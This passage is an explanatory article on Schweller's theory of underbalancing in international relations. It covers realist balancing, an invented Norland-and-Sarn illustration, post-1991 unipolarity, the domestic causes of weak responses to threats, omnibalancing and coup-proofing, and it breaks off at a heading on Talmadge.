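# Underbalancing: how domestic politics keeps states from countering foreign threats

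## What balancing is and what counts as underbalancing

In international relations, a state underbalances when it faces a dangerous power that it could help stop, but fails to arm or find allies on anything like the necessary scale. The American political scientist Randall Schweller set out a theory of underbalancing in an article, *Unanswered Threats* (2004), and a 2006 book of the same title. The notorious case is Britain in the 1930s, which rearmed late and inadequately while Germany prepared for war. Schweller blames domestic politics, meaning leaders who disagree about the threat, divided elites, fractured societies and insecure governments.

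The explanation is aimed at realists, theorists who treat world politics as a contest for power and security. They have long held that threatened states respond, and the most influential of them built a theory on that expectation.

### Why realists expect states to balance

Kenneth Waltz founded structural realism with *Theory of International Politics* (1979). The theory assumes that states want at least to survive and that no authority stands above them, so a state under attack cannot count on anyone to rescue it. Its survival depends on how strong it is compared with potential attackers. One state's gain in power therefore worries the others even when its government means no harm, because that government may change its intentions or be replaced by a hostile one. The others have reason to offset its power early, which realists call balancing. A balance of power can form without any statesman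 wanting one, roughly as a market price results from people looking after their own interests. Waltz's *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) gives the usual historical examples: Charles V of Spain, Louis XIV, Napoleon, Wilhelm II and Hitler each made a bid for dominance, and other states reacted.

A state can balance internally, with its own arms and resources, or externally, through alliances. Internal balancing is slow, and the government has to raise the money and soldiers from its own society, but no foreign partner can withdraw them at the last moment. An alliance can add a great deal of strength quickly, but every member is tempted to contribute less and rely on the others.

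A threatened state also has alternatives to balancing. It can pass the buck, leaving another state to resist a shared threat. It can bandwagon, which means aligning with the stronger or threatening state. Or it can appease, offering concessions and hoping the other side will be satisfied and stop. If the other side's grievance is real and limited, a concession may be much less harmful than a war, though appeasement has had a bad reputation since the Munich agreement of 1938.

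Waltz thought bandwagoning uncommon among states with a real choice, since a state that helps the stronger side win is then at its mercy. Stephen Walt, another realist, agreed but argued that states balance against threats rather than power as such. How threatening a state is depends on its size, distance, offensive weapons and apparent intentions. For most of European history, the two versions lead to similar predictions. The predictions differ when one state is far stronger than all the others but most of them do not feel threatened by it, as was roughly the case after 1991.

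Balance-of-power theory explains less about what a particular country does in a particular year than critics of realism sometimes assume. Waltz wrote that "structures shape and shove; they do not determine the actions of states". The theory is about the pressures on states and the patterns that result over time. One government that fails to act against a threat therefore does not refute it, though a great many such failures would be a problem for it.

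Neoclassical realism tries to explain what individual governments do. Gideon Rose named it in *Neoclassical Realism and Theories of Foreign Policy* (1998), a review of five books, one of them by Schweller. Rose doubted that either domestic politics or the international system could explain foreign policy alone, since states with similar political systems often behave differently abroad and states in similar international positions don't always act alike. Neoclassical realists start with a country's relative power, which limits what it can try to do, and then look at how governments turn that power into decisions. Leaders act on the balance of power as they perceive it, and they may misjudge it. They also have to extract resources from their societies, and some governments are much better at this than others. On Rose's account, international pressure narrows a government's options without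 determining which one it chooses. That leaves room for the questions that open Taliaferro, Lobell and Ripsman's introduction to *Neoclassical realism, the state, and foreign policy*, such as what happens when there is disagreement about a foreign threat and how far domestic groups can bargain with leaders over policy. Critics doubt that the result is still a single coherent theory.

### Schweller's definition

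Schweller defines underbalancing as absent or inefficient balancing against "a dangerous and unappeasable aggressor" when the state's own efforts are "essential to deter or defeat it". The wording comes from his 2006 book, as quoted in R. McKay Stangler's 2012 review for E-International Relations. A case must meet all four conditions in this definition to count as underbalancing.

The target must pose a danger of aggression; great strength alone is not enough. On this point Schweller is closer to Walt than to Waltz.

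The threatening state also has to be an aggressor that no reasonable concession would satisfy. Schweller distinguishes rising powers with limited aims from revolutionary ones, and a government can mistake either kind for the other. Stangler explains that a government that mistakes a revolutionary power for one with limited aims lets it go on making gains. A government that makes the opposite mistake may, through its own hostility, turn the other state into the threat it feared.

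The state's response must also be absent or inadequate. Schweller's 2004 article includes states that never recognise the danger, states that choose not to react to it, and states that respond in "paltry and imprudent ways". Counting weak responses is sensible because governments rarely do nothing, but anyone who alleges underbalancing then needs some idea of how much would have been enough.

The last condition, that the state's efforts are essential, is the easiest to overlook. It requires that other states be unable to counter the threat without this state's help, and that its contribution be large enough to matter. A state that stays out is therefore not underbalancing if its neighbours are already containing the threat, or if its whole army would make no difference.

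Two of the four conditions, danger and appeasability, depend largely on what another government intends, which outsiders usually learn for certain only when it is too late to be useful. Schweller concedes that without hindsight "it is often a very tricky business to infer intentions from behavior", but still presents the framework as a tool for judging events as they unfold. Stangler was not fully persuaded, and this doubt is reasonable. If the label is applied only to cases in which the aggressor eventually attacked, it partly reflects the outcome. A fair test has to be based on what the government could have known at the time.

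### One invented country, four verdicts

Schweller contrasts underbalancing with three other outcomes: appropriate balancing, overbalancing and nonbalancing. An invented case shows how little separates them.

Suppose Norland has six army divisions and can afford ten. Its neighbour Sarn has massed 24, intends to conquer Norland, and would respond to any concession by demanding more. The defenders need 18 divisions to hold the border, and Norland's one ally can send eight. Norland expands its army to ten, which brings the combined force to 18, and Sarn is deterred or beaten. This is appropriate balancing because the threat is real and the response is in proportion to it.

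If Sarn instead had no designs on Norland and kept its 24 divisions because it feared a third country, Norland would be overbalancing by raising its army to ten. Overbalancing means arming against a state wrongly taken for a threat. The wasted money may be the smaller part of the damage, because Sarn's generals would see four new divisions across the border and may conclude that Norland is a threat.

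In another version of the example, Sarn is hostile again and only Norland's response differs. The government asks for a new tax to fund the extra divisions, parliament splits over who should pay it, and the army stays at six divisions. With the ally's eight, that makes 14, four short of the number needed at the border, so Norland has underbalanced. It would still have underbalanced if parliament had compromised on one extra division, or even three.

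If Norland still has six divisions and the only change is that its ally can now send 18 and is firmly committed to doing so, Norland no longer needs the extra four and can defensibly leave its army as it is. Schweller calls this nonbalancing, and it is also buck-passing. Nonbalancing can take other forms. If the ally still had only eight divisions but Sarn wanted only a disputed strip of marsh and would stop once it had it, Norland could hand over the marsh and leave its army unchanged.

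Norland has the same six divisions in the underbalancing case and the nonbalancing case. Its defence budget does not distinguish the two, so low military spending alone cannot establish underbalancing. Words like "buck-passing" and "appeasement" describe what a state does, whereas Schweller's four categories classify its policy by whether it suited the circumstances. Passing the buck to a strong and willing ally is nonbalancing, but the same policy is underbalancing if the ally turns out to be weak or unwilling and there was good reason to know it.

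Suppose instead that Sarn is so strong that the defenders would need 60 divisions, and Norland and its ally can field at most 18 together. Norland's restraint is then hard to call underbalancing, however hostile Sarn may be, because the extra effort would neither deter nor defeat Sarn.

### Did anyone underbalance against the United States?

When the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, the United States no longer had a rival of comparable strength. Political scientists call such a system unipolar. On a plain reading of structural realism, the other major states should have built up their arms or banded together, but for years they did little of either.

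Waltz expected a balance of power to return. He thought unipolarity was the least durable arrangement, partly because a dominant power wears itself down by taking on too many tasks abroad, and partly because weaker states worry about its future conduct even when it behaves well. He explained the delay by noting that enough great powers had survived earlier great wars to form a new balance quickly, but this time too few remained. Realists could predict that a balance would return but not when, which is reasonable but makes the prediction hard to disprove. William Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued instead that American predominance was both durable and peaceful. In a passage quoted in *Unrest Assured*, a later critique by Nuno Monteiro, Wohlforth judged that no state was likely to match the United States in any of the underlying elements of power for many decades.

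According to Schweller, as quoted in Luke Herrington's 2012 review for E-International Relations, the other great powers did not balance because they were too weak and, "more important", because they saw their own well-being as "inextricably tied up with the well-being of the hegemon", the dominant state. If that is right, their inaction was nonbalancing, because they had no aggressor to resist and no means of resisting one.

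For the claim of underbalancing against America to hold, both parts would have to be wrong. The part about weakness is open to dispute. Even Waltz, who blamed the slow response on a shortage of great powers, wrote that the European Union had the population, resources, technology and military capabilities it needed, and lacked only the organisation and the collective will to use them. That sounds a lot like Schweller's theory, since a union that can act in foreign policy only when all its members consent is close to an extreme case of a divided elite. The great powers in Schweller's own passage are also states that might one day become America's equals or combine against it, so they were weak partly because they had not combined.

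The charge of underbalancing still fails on the other part of Schweller's definition unless the United States threatened these states as a dangerous aggressor that no accommodation would satisfy. It is very hard to believe that Germany or Japan faced such an aggressor in the 1990s. Waltz says that unbalanced power is a potential danger whoever holds it, and points to a century of American interventions in Central America. A potential danger is enough for his theory, but Schweller's definition requires an actual aggressor. The missing coalition against the United States can therefore be a puzzle for structural realism without being a case of underbalancing.

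Schweller says that the other great powers *perceived* their interests as tied to America's, but they could have been mistaken, and failing to recognise a threat is one way to underbalance. We therefore have to ask whether their interests really were aligned with America's. There is fair evidence that the European allies' interests were, or at least that these allies preferred American leadership to the alternatives. Waltz cites a senior European diplomat who said that Europeans could agree on American leadership but not on that of one of their own. Shared interests explain German or Japanese conduct well but Russian or Chinese conduct less well, so for Russia and China the argument has to rest more on their lack of means to balance.

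Underbalancing against Russia is a separate claim from underbalancing against the United States, though the two are easy to confuse because both concern Europe after 1991. Defense Priorities (2024), an American think tank, points out that the balance of power can be assessed globally or region by region. The claim about the United States is global, and Russia is one of the states that might have balanced against it. The claim about Russia is regional, with Russia as the aggressor and its European neighbours as the states that may have done too little. To establish it, one would have to show that Russia had become a danger that concessions would not remove, that there was reason to see this at the time, and that European efforts were needed despite American protection. None of that depends on what the United States intended towards Europe, so one can consistently hold that Europeans were right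 not to arm against the United States but wrong not to arm against Russia. The American alliance is relevant to both claims, but in different ways. It is a reason to think that Europe had nothing to fear from the United States, and it is also how Europe may have left the work of countering Russia to someone else.

Herrington thinks Schweller treats unipolarity too briefly. The usual view is that the balance of power exists to prevent any state from becoming a hegemon, as the Italian city-states tried to do with the Peace of Lodi in 1454. The existence of a hegemon therefore already seems to be a problem for the theory, and explaining why no state balances against it afterwards leaves out how it arose. Herrington suggests that underbalancing may help create unipolar systems in the first place, a possibility Schweller never considers. Herrington acknowledges that some theorists see hegemony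 as compatible with a balance of power, since nineteenth-century Britain arguably used the European balance for its own ends.

The suggestion does not explain 1991 well. The United States became the only superpower because its rival collapsed, and Western Europe and Japan had spent the Cold War on the American side against what they saw as the greater threat. It is hard to identify a moment when they should have checked American growth and failed to. Herrington's objection to the definition is still a good one. Suppose Norland keeps its six divisions for ten years while a hostile Sarn grows from 24 to 80. By the tenth year Norland is too weak for its efforts to matter, so its inaction counts as nonbalancing, but in the first year four more divisions would have held the border. Anyone who excuses a state as too weak to balance has to say when it became too weak and whether it could have acted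 before then.

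## Schweller's four domestic causes and how they combine

Balance-of-power theory treats a threatened state as a single actor that notices a danger and responds. Schweller accepts that such a state would balance much as the theory predicts, but thinks few states are like this. Ministers, parties, agencies and generals argue over arms and alliances, and whoever wins then needs money and recruits from a public that may have other priorities. Schweller identifies four features of a country that affect this process: elite consensus, elite cohesion, social cohesion and regime vulnerability.

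Elite consensus and elite cohesion determine a state's willingness to balance, while social cohesion and regime vulnerability determine its ability to do so. A government may do too little because its leaders never agree to do more, or because they agree but cannot get the resources. The two failures look alike from abroad, but better intelligence about the enemy might persuade doubtful leaders, while it would do little for a government that cannot collect a new tax.

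Willingness and ability affect each other. Leaders who know that the public will refuse to make sacrifices have a reason not to ask for them, and perhaps a reason not to look too closely at the threat. In Stangler's reading of the book, domestic constraints keep a state from recognizing the danger as well as from responding to it.

### Agreement and division among leaders

Elite consensus is agreement among decision makers that a threat exists, and on how serious it is and what to do about it. Balancing needs a lot of agreement because it is politically risky and uses up money and people, and an alliance may limit a country's freedom to decide for itself. Leaders will rarely accept these burdens when half of them doubt the danger. Even after everyone has accepted that the threat is real, the agreement can break down over how much to spend or whether to spend it on ships, soldiers or subsidies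 to an ally.

Observers can check for consensus fairly directly. In the master's thesis *The Philippines' Changing Foreign Policy Strategy toward China and the United States*, Sok (2024) applies the theory to Rodrigo Duterte's presidency, using a list of questions from an earlier study of Indonesia. The questions are whether leaders agree that there is a threat, and whether they agree on its nature and extent, the best remedy, and the domestic political risks and drawbacks of acting. Observers can find the answers in speeches, policy papers, interviews and memoirs. Memoirs and private papers are probably more reliable, since a cabinet can hide a split from the public for years.

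Elite cohesion is the degree to which the political leadership is free of lasting internal divisions. These divisions may come from ideology, religion, class, ethnicity, region, party faction or the rival interests of government departments. Cohesion describes the leadership's unity in general, unlike consensus, which concerns one particular threat. Most leaderships fall between complete polarisation and a uniform ideology.

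Divided leaders weaken a state's response to a threat in several ways. If the state has more than one dangerous neighbour, they may disagree about which is worse, and therefore about whom to ally with. Each agency also has its own goals and constituents. In the worst case Schweller considers, one faction collaborates with the foreign enemy to gain an advantage over its opponents at home.

Cohesion is harder to observe than consensus, and the two are easily confused. Sok's thesis, for example, measures cohesion with the Indonesian list, which is mostly about the threat and the remedy. One way to tell cohesion from consensus is to look at disputes unrelated to the foreign threat. If the politicians who disagree about rearmament also oppose each other over schools, land and religion, the problem is probably a lack of cohesion. A rearmament dispute that divides politicians who are usually on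 the same side is more likely a sincere disagreement about the enemy.

A state with a divided leadership can still act. Syahri (2025) compared Iraq and Lebanon during the Syrian civil war, two countries with similar systems for sharing power between religious communities. In Iraq, competing militias gridlocked the government, an outcome Syahri calls "factional paralysis". In Lebanon, the armed movement Hezbollah was strong enough to reverse the state's official policy of neutrality on its own, which Syahri calls "factional capture". Syahri traces both outcomes to the same logic of underbalancing. Lebanon had a vigorous policy towards Syria, but a faction had made it, so an observer looking only for deadlock would have missed the problem.

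### Society and the government's hold on power

Social cohesion is the strength of the ties that bind a society's groups to one another and to its institutions. Citizens can disagree bitterly about a tax and still be cohesive in the theory's sense if they accept that parliament has the right to impose it. In a cohesive society, most people pay their taxes and report for duty when the army calls them up. In a fragmented one, some groups regard the foreign danger as somebody else's problem, and leaders who expect resistance conclude that the burden of balancing would be too great. Schweller thinks extreme fragmentation can even lead to surrender or civil war.

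Nationalism can supply some of the missing unity. Schweller argues in a later paper, *China's Aspirations and the Clash of Nationalisms in East Asia*, that nationalist feeling among China's neighbours helps their leaders win public support for military preparation.

Signs of weak social cohesion include draft evasion, tax resistance, separatist movements, and large gaps between communities in their trust of the courts, the police and parliament. Opinion polls about the foreign threat are easier to find, and Sok relies on them. In a 2018 survey by Social Weather Stations, a Philippine research institute, 84 per cent of respondents opposed their government's inaction over Chinese aggression in the West Philippine Sea. A year later, 78 per cent said that relations with the United States were more important than relations with China. These figures are good evidence that Filipinos largely agreed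 about China, but much weaker evidence of whether the country's regions, classes and religions felt bound to each other, which is what one must know to apply the theory.

Regime vulnerability is how easily voters, rivals or rebels could remove the government or the whole political system. A cabinet that may lose the next election is vulnerable, and so is a monarchy that a riot could bring down, though the monarchy has more to lose. Signs of vulnerability include a small governing majority, a strong opposition, an army of doubtful loyalty and a recent history of coups or mass protest. A vulnerable government's orders usually carry less weight. It may also struggle to alarm the public about a foreign enemy, because people who think their rulers are illegitimate are likely to suspect that the warning is an excuse.

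The Philippine case complicates the prediction that vulnerability weakens a state's response to a threat, because on Sok's account it pushed the government towards balancing. Duterte came to office in 2016 wanting closer ties with China and fewer American soldiers in the country. After the siege of the city of Marawi in 2017, the armed forces pressed him to reconsider, and 200 to 300 American troops returned. Senators also criticised his mild reaction to Chinese incidents at sea. Sok counts this opposition as government vulnerability and concludes that vulnerability and social cohesion were the most important factors in Duterte's later move back towards the American alliance.

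The example is weaker than it looks because the returning troops came to help fight insurgents and Duterte's approval ratings stayed fairly high throughout. Still, a vulnerable government's response does seem to depend on what the people who could remove it want. If the generals want an alliance against the foreign power and can put pressure on the president, the president's weakness may lead to a stronger response.

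### Why governments hesitate to tax, conscript and arm their own people

Domestic politics affects a country's military strength through extraction, the process by which a government raises money, people and materials from its society for foreign policy. Traditional measures of power count population, industry, natural resources and existing forces. Schweller adds the factors that affect how well a state turns its population, industry and resources into forces, such as the structure of the state, the competence of its administration, the quality of its institutions and the political attitudes of its people. Balance-of-power theory takes this conversion for granted. If one country has twice the resources of another but its government can raise only half as large a share of them, the two can field armies of the same size.

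Each step in extraction is risky for a government that fears its own public. A new tax gives the opposition an issue and may take money from the government's supporters. Conscription goes further because it takes people's sons, and it works only if most families comply without force. Arming much of the population may be the most dangerous step, since a government that expects a revolt would be training and equipping people who might join it. A bigger regular army is not necessarily safer, because its officers may belong to a rival faction.

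Rulers in this position have to choose between two dangers. Schweller describes the choice facing British governments in the 1930s as "the trade-off between internal and external stability". A foreign invasion would be a catastrophe but may never come, while a tax revolt or a lost election could come within the year. Leaving the country underdefended can therefore be rational from the government's point of view. This is a problem for structural realism, which assumes that the state's survival and its rulers' interests coincide.

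Alliances can help a government avoid this problem, because it doesn't have to conscript an ally's soldiers. Sok infers from the theory that a government afraid of losing office will struggle to raise resources at home and will be more likely to look for allies, since it would rather give up some autonomy than lose power. Chi (2014), in *Underbalancing and State Policies*, a dissertation on China and its neighbours, also insists on separating internal from external balancing because the two require different resources.

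Regime vulnerability pushes a government towards alliances, but a lack of elite cohesion can prevent it from making any. An alliance requires leaders who can agree on an ally and partners who believe the agreement will outlast the present cabinet.

Chi's deeper objection is that a rising power can anticipate balancing and use trade, diplomacy, and cultural and security initiatives to discourage it. Chi argues that China did this with both Japan and the Southeast Asian states after the Cold War, and that their weak response cannot be understood without it. If so, some of what looks like domestic division is partly the rising power's doing. A business lobby that opposes rearmament because it sells to the rising power is a domestic constraint, but the rising power may have cultivated it. Schweller's theory can accommodate such cases because it already includes factions that favour the enemy,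 but it explains little about when the enemy will succeed in creating them.

### The order of causes and the five schemes

Three of the four causes work largely through the fourth, elite consensus, rather than simply adding to its effect. In the general model in Schweller's book, as Sok describes it, when an external threat rises, the country's social cohesion, elite cohesion and government vulnerability together shape whether its elite reaches a consensus on strategy. The state then balances or fails to.

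Schweller does not expect every cause to operate in every case. His general model allows several distinct routes to underbalancing. The book derives five causal schemes from the theory and tests them on interwar Britain and France, on France from 1877 to 1913, and on the war of 1864 to 1870 between Paraguay and its neighbours. These schemes need not match the model's routes one for one.

In the shortest causal chain, the threat leads directly to disagreement among leaders, even though the country is united and the government is secure. The leaders interpret the evidence differently, so they respond late or with half measures.

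A longer route begins with hostility between elite factions. Leaders may see the danger clearly, but each faction worries about who will gain from the response. French republicans in the 1880s, for example, feared that military spending would strengthen the royalists and the Church. When a threat appears, the divided elite cannot agree on a remedy, so the state responds weakly.

In another sequence, the trouble starts with the public. A fragmented public does not feel threatened or will not comply, the government fears for its survival, and leaders consider how a serious effort would hurt them at home. They may then all agree to do very little. This sequence includes a psychological step, because leaders are predicting how the public will react, and they may be wrong. For example, a government may never propose a tax that voters would have accepted, because it is sure they would reject it.

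The most destructive route combines these causes. Social divisions spread to the leadership and weaken the government, which gives each faction more reason to focus on who will rule next than on the foreign threat. By the time the leaders discuss the threat, they disagree about both the danger and how to respond, and they could not pay for a response even if they agreed.

Theorists of group conflict, in particular Lewis Coser in the 1950s, argued that a serious outside threat makes a group more united. If that always happened, it could break any of these causal chains, because a rising threat would repair the social divisions that prevent balancing, and severe underbalancing would be rare. Schweller's theory therefore needs the effect to be conditional: a threat unites a society that already sees itself as a society in danger, but may break up one that is badly divided. A good deal of the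 theory depends on how often each occurs, which is an empirical question.

Elite consensus comes last in the sequence, but Schweller concludes that it is not necessarily "a sufficient condition for appropriate balancing behavior". British leaders eventually agreed that Germany was a threat, but then divided between a more active form of appeasement and Winston Churchill's proposal for a grand alliance with France and the Soviet Union.

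The British example is weaker evidence than it seems that consensus can fail to produce balancing, because the theory's own definition of consensus includes agreement on what to do, which the British lacked. Two other arguments are stronger. Leaders can agree on the wrong policy, as when a cabinet unanimously favours appeasing an enemy that cannot be appeased. They can also agree on the right policy but be unable to carry it out, because the public will not pay for it or the government would fall if it tried.

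### Norland with one thing wrong at a time

Norland, the invented country that has six army divisions and can afford ten, illustrates the theory's predictions. Its hostile neighbour Sarn has 24 divisions. Norland and its ally need 18 to hold the border, and the ally can send eight.

In the first case, all four conditions are favourable. Norland's ministers agree that Sarn means to attack and that Norland needs a larger army. The parties trust each other on defence, people in every province pay their taxes, and the government is secure in office for the next four years. Parliament passes a new tax, the army grows to ten divisions, and Norland holds its border. Structural realism predicts the same outcome, so explaining it doesn't require Schweller's theory.

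In the next case, only elite consensus is missing. Half the cabinet thinks Sarn's army is meant for a third country. Since the ministers respect each other, they compromise on one extra division and a review in two years. This leaves the defenders with 15 divisions, which is too few. But this is the easiest failure to repair. If Sarn starts moving bridging equipment to the border, the doubters will probably change their minds, and a united country with a secure government can then act quickly. The evidence may still come too late to raise and train the other three divisions.

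Suppose instead that everyone accepts that Sarn is dangerous, but Norland's two main parties have hated each other for a generation. Most army officers belong to one party, and the other suspects that new divisions will be used against it at home. One party values the existing alliance, while the other wants to replace it. The theory predicts that policy will stop and start, with one cabinet expanding the army and the next suspending the expansion. The ally, unsure who will be in charge next year, begins to hedge its promise of eight divisions. More intelligence about Sarn would not help much, because the parties already agree that it is dangerous.

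When leaders are united but society is fragmented, the government easily decides to balance but struggles to carry out the decision. Suppose people in Norland's coastal provinces have never accepted rule from the capital. Parliament votes for four new divisions, but so many coastal recruits fail to appear that the army can fill only two, and it has to keep one existing division on the coast to deal with unrest. Norland then has seven divisions for the border. With the ally's eight, that makes 15, the same as in the case of the doubtful cabinet, even though the leaders this time did everything that balancing requires of leaders under Schweller's theory.

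Finally, suppose society is cohesive and the leaders agree, but the government is two seats from defeat with an election due in the autumn. The opposition also wants Norland defended but promises to repeal any new tax. The government's obvious course is to keep the army at six divisions and ask the ally for more. If the ally can raise its contribution from eight divisions to 12, the defenders reach 18 and Norland has balanced by external means. If the ally can send only eight, the total is 14 and Norland has underbalanced. Regime vulnerability thus leads the government to seek foreign troops instead of raising its own, which becomes dangerous only when the ally can't send enough. A government that feared revolution would probably do the same but be even less willing to arm its own citizens.

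If all four conditions are bad, Schweller predicts that Norland will be nearly paralyzed. Some of its politicians may ask Sarn for help against their rivals, and Sarn may not need all of its 24 divisions.

In the general model, social division and a weak government make elite agreement less likely, so a country seldom has just one of these problems. Schweller therefore expects underbalancing mostly from incoherent, fragmented states, where the causes reinforce each other. This interaction also makes it hard for anyone coding real cases to tell which cause produced the underbalancing.

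### United states without an enemy, and whether kings balanced better

If Norland stayed united and well governed but Sarn no longer threatened it, its government could still raise large armies with popular support, though it would no longer need them for defence. Schweller's theory implies that a highly coherent state without a threat tends to expand, because it can use for conquest the same capacity to extract resources that would let it balance against a threat. Neighbours that underbalance because they are divided make expansion more tempting, since they are unlikely to resist effectively. The book's example is Paraguay before the war of 1864.

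Since the theory starts from relative power, the corollary should apply only to coherent states that are strong enough, compared with their neighbours, to expand without unacceptable losses. Denmark and Norway are among the most cohesive countries, but neither has recently tried to conquer another. Even in a strong state, coherence seems to make expansion possible without explaining why a government would want it. Nationalism is a plausible motive. In the later paper on East Asia, Schweller argues that nationalism, combined with China's power, makes Chinese foreign policy more assertive whether or not the country keeps rising. If so, nationalism both helps China's neighbours to arm and increases the threat they face from China.

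On a rival view of aggression, a divided elite can also overexpand. Richard Rosecrance, reviewing the book for *Political Science Quarterly*, concluded from it that domestic uncertainties can upset realist predictions in either direction, producing "hyper-aggression or hypo-assertion". He also mentions the logroll, in which interest groups trade support. If the supporters of the army and the navy back each other's plans, for example, a country may end up with more foreign adventures than either group wanted. On this account, the corollary's link between unity and expansion is at best a partial explanation of aggression.

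Schweller's broadest claim is that balancing should be less dependable now than it was under the kings whose wars supplied much of the original evidence for balance-of-power theory. If balancing depends on states acting as units, it should have been most reliable when a few people made foreign policy and did not have to explain it to anyone. An absolute monarch could change allies quickly, dismiss a minister who objected, and fight with professional soldiers instead of drafted citizens. Pluralist politics, in which parties, interest groups and voters all have a say, brought more people into the decision and gave many of them a way to block it. It also created rival claims on the budget, such as the social programmes that British voters wanted in the Depression instead of armaments.

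This is persuasive as a claim about willingness, since fewer people had to agree and they had less reason to care what the public thought. It is much less convincing as a claim about ability. Absolute monarchs often found it hard to raise money, partly because their nobles had privileges and their subjects had no say in how the crown spent it. Parliamentary Britain borrowed more cheaply than absolutist France for most of the eighteenth century, and the French crown's debts helped cause the revolution of 1789. Mass politics later allowed governments to tax and conscript on a scale that Louis XIV could not have attempted. Pluralism seems to have made it harder for governments to decide to balance, but allowed them to commit far more resources once they did. A democracy may therefore respond to a threat more slowly than a monarchy but become stronger in the end if it has enough time to mobilize.

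## Rulers who fear domestic rivals more than foreign powers

In Schweller's theory, a vulnerable government may want to resist a foreign threat but struggle to find the means. In 1991 the American political scientist Steven David argued, less charitably, that many rulers mainly want to stay in power and that the people most likely to remove them live in the same country. David called their behaviour omnibalancing because they choose their alignments to counter every threat to their rule, including domestic ones.

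David was writing about the Third World, where this fear was well founded. David counted at least 183 successful coups and 174 failed ones there between 1945 and mid-1985, or almost nine attempts a year. Foreigners played a significant part in backing or suppressing only about a tenth of them.

### The ruler's calculation

Omnibalancing starts from the ruler's survival in office rather than the state's survival, which is the starting point of structural realism. Miller (2002), in *Sources of Inter-State Alignments*, quotes David's view that Third World leaders look for the outside power "most likely to do whatever necessary to keep them in power". If the most urgent danger is a coup or a rebellion, the ruler needs a patron who will send money, weapons or troops to use against it. The best available patron may itself threaten the country, but the ruler can accept this as long as the foreign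 danger is less pressing than the domestic one. Outsiders would then see a weak state bandwagoning with a strong one, whereas David would say that the ruler is appeasing a secondary enemy to balance against the main one.

David expected this only where rulers are weak and illegitimate and the stakes of domestic politics are very high. Richard Harknett and Jeffrey VanDenBerg later made the conditions more specific: people have competing national allegiances, the leadership lacks legitimacy, and the state is the main source of wealth. The last condition matters because a ruler who loses office also loses access to most of the country's money. Harknett and VanDenBerg added that rulers can appease domestic enemies too, for instance by giving them a share of the spoils.

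### Ethiopia and Egypt

One of David's two main cases is Ethiopia under Mengistu Haile Mariam, an army officer who won control of the ruling military committee in early 1977. That April, according to the Heritage Foundation's *War in the Horn of Africa* (1978), Ethiopia's 22-year alliance with the United States broke down, and Mengistu turned rapidly to the Soviet Union and Cuba. He did so even though Soviet weapons had made neighbouring Somalia strong enough to invade Ethiopia, which it did on 23 July. David argues that Mengistu could not stay in power without dealing with the separatists in Eritrea, and needed a patron who would supply the means. Ideology played little part in his choice. When Soviet support declined in the late 1980s, he retreated from Marxism-Leninism and restored military ties with Israel.

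Ordinary balancing explains much of this equally well. Ethiopia faced an invasion, and winning over the invader's arms supplier was an excellent way to resist it. Mengistu switched before the invasion, which slightly supports David's argument, but Somali-backed guerrillas were already fighting in the disputed region.

Egypt moved in the opposite direction. Anwar Sadat inherited a Soviet alliance in 1970, along with rivals with good connections in Moscow. He jailed the rivals in 1971, expelled the Soviet military advisers a year later, and by the end of the decade had made Egypt an American client at peace with Israel. David argues that Sadat faced mostly domestic threats and that the United States was better able to help him with them. But Egypt also wanted the Sinai peninsula back from Israel, and only the United States had much influence over the Israelis, so a president who cared only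 about the national interest might have made the same switch. The switch did not keep Sadat safe. Islamist soldiers who hated the peace with Israel assassinated him in 1981. Shama finds that Sadat's successor, Hosni Mubarak, similarly practiced appeasement abroad and concentrated on enemies at home.

### A test on Russia's neighbours

Miller tested a version of the theory on the former Soviet republics. After 1991 Russia was by far the strongest state in the region, and some of its politicians talked as if the empire might return. The small Baltic states turned firmly to the West, but Ukraine and Uzbekistan, two of the larger republics best placed to resist Russia, had moved back towards it by 2000. Miller proposed that alignment depended on how threatened a leader was at home and how much the country's economy depended on Russia. Miller expected leaders with both problems to align closely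 with Russia, those with neither to keep their distance, and the rest to fall somewhere between.

Uzbekistan's president, Islam Karimov, fits this pattern quite well. He joined a Russian-led security treaty when civil war in neighbouring Tajikistan threatened to spread. By 1995 Uzbekistan no longer needed Russian oil, and by 1997 the Tajik war was dying down. Karimov declined to renew the treaty in 1999. Then Islamist militants began raiding from Tajikistan and Afghanistan, and he resumed security cooperation with Russia. After September 2001 the United States offered help against the same militants, so Karimov needed Russia less. This sequence is useful evidence because his policy changed several times while Russia remained the dominant regional power.

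In Ukraine, President Leonid Kuchma sought Russian support after a scandal over a journalist's death set off large protests in the winter of 2000. His fear of losing power probably contributed to this choice, but Ukraine also owed billions of dollars for Russian energy. Miller concludes that economic dependence was the main obstacle to a more independent policy.

In both cases, it is unclear whether the threat counts as domestic. The militants Karimov faced came over the border, and Miller acknowledges that Russia sometimes supplied separatists so that a government would ask for Russian help. A ruler who gives in to Russia under those conditions isn't putting a domestic threat ahead of a foreign one, because Russia is behind both.

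Aligning with Russia was not necessarily underbalancing either, since Russia was not preparing to conquer Uzbekistan in 1999. Omnibalancing explains why rulers choose odd allies, but researchers have to establish case by case whether those rulers neglect a serious foreign threat as a result.

### How coup-proofing weakens an army

Rulers who fear a coup can also reorganise their armed forces to prevent one, which political scientists call coup-proofing. To stage a coup, officers have to trust each other, plan in secret, and move their units together before the ruler can react. Armies need much the same trust and coordination to win battles, so it is very hard for a ruler to deny them to plotters without also making the army worse at fighting.

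Rulers who fear a coup often start by creating a rival force, such as a presidential guard or a party militia, to fight the regular army if it marches on the palace. This force takes weapons and good recruits that would otherwise go to the army. In wartime the two may refuse to cooperate, and the ruler may be afraid to send the new force to the front.

The ruler also gives commands to relatives, members of the same sect and officers with no following of their own, and has reason to remove a talented general whose soldiers are devoted to him. The resulting commanders are unlikely to rebel, but they are also less likely to know what to do when the enemy breaks through.

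The ruler then restricts training, especially large exercises that combine several units, because an exercise with live ammunition near the capital looks a lot like the beginning of a coup. But tank crews, infantry and artillery who have never practised together can't suddenly learn to fight together under fire.

Finally, the ruler takes control of orders and information. Commanders have to ask the palace before moving, report through separate channels, and avoid talking to neighbouring units. This makes conspiracy difficult, but a battalion may not learn that the one beside it has retreated, and permission to counterattack arrives too late.

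All this can happen in a state with a large defence budget. Suppose Norland, the invented country whose defenders need 18 divisions at the border, is a dictatorship with ten divisions of its own and eight from its ally. On paper it has balanced. But the dictator keeps three of Norland's divisions around the capital to watch the other seven, so only 15 reach the border, and those seven have never trained together. Anyone who judged Norland's response by its spending or the size of its army would miss the problem.

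### Talmadge's comparison of armies at war

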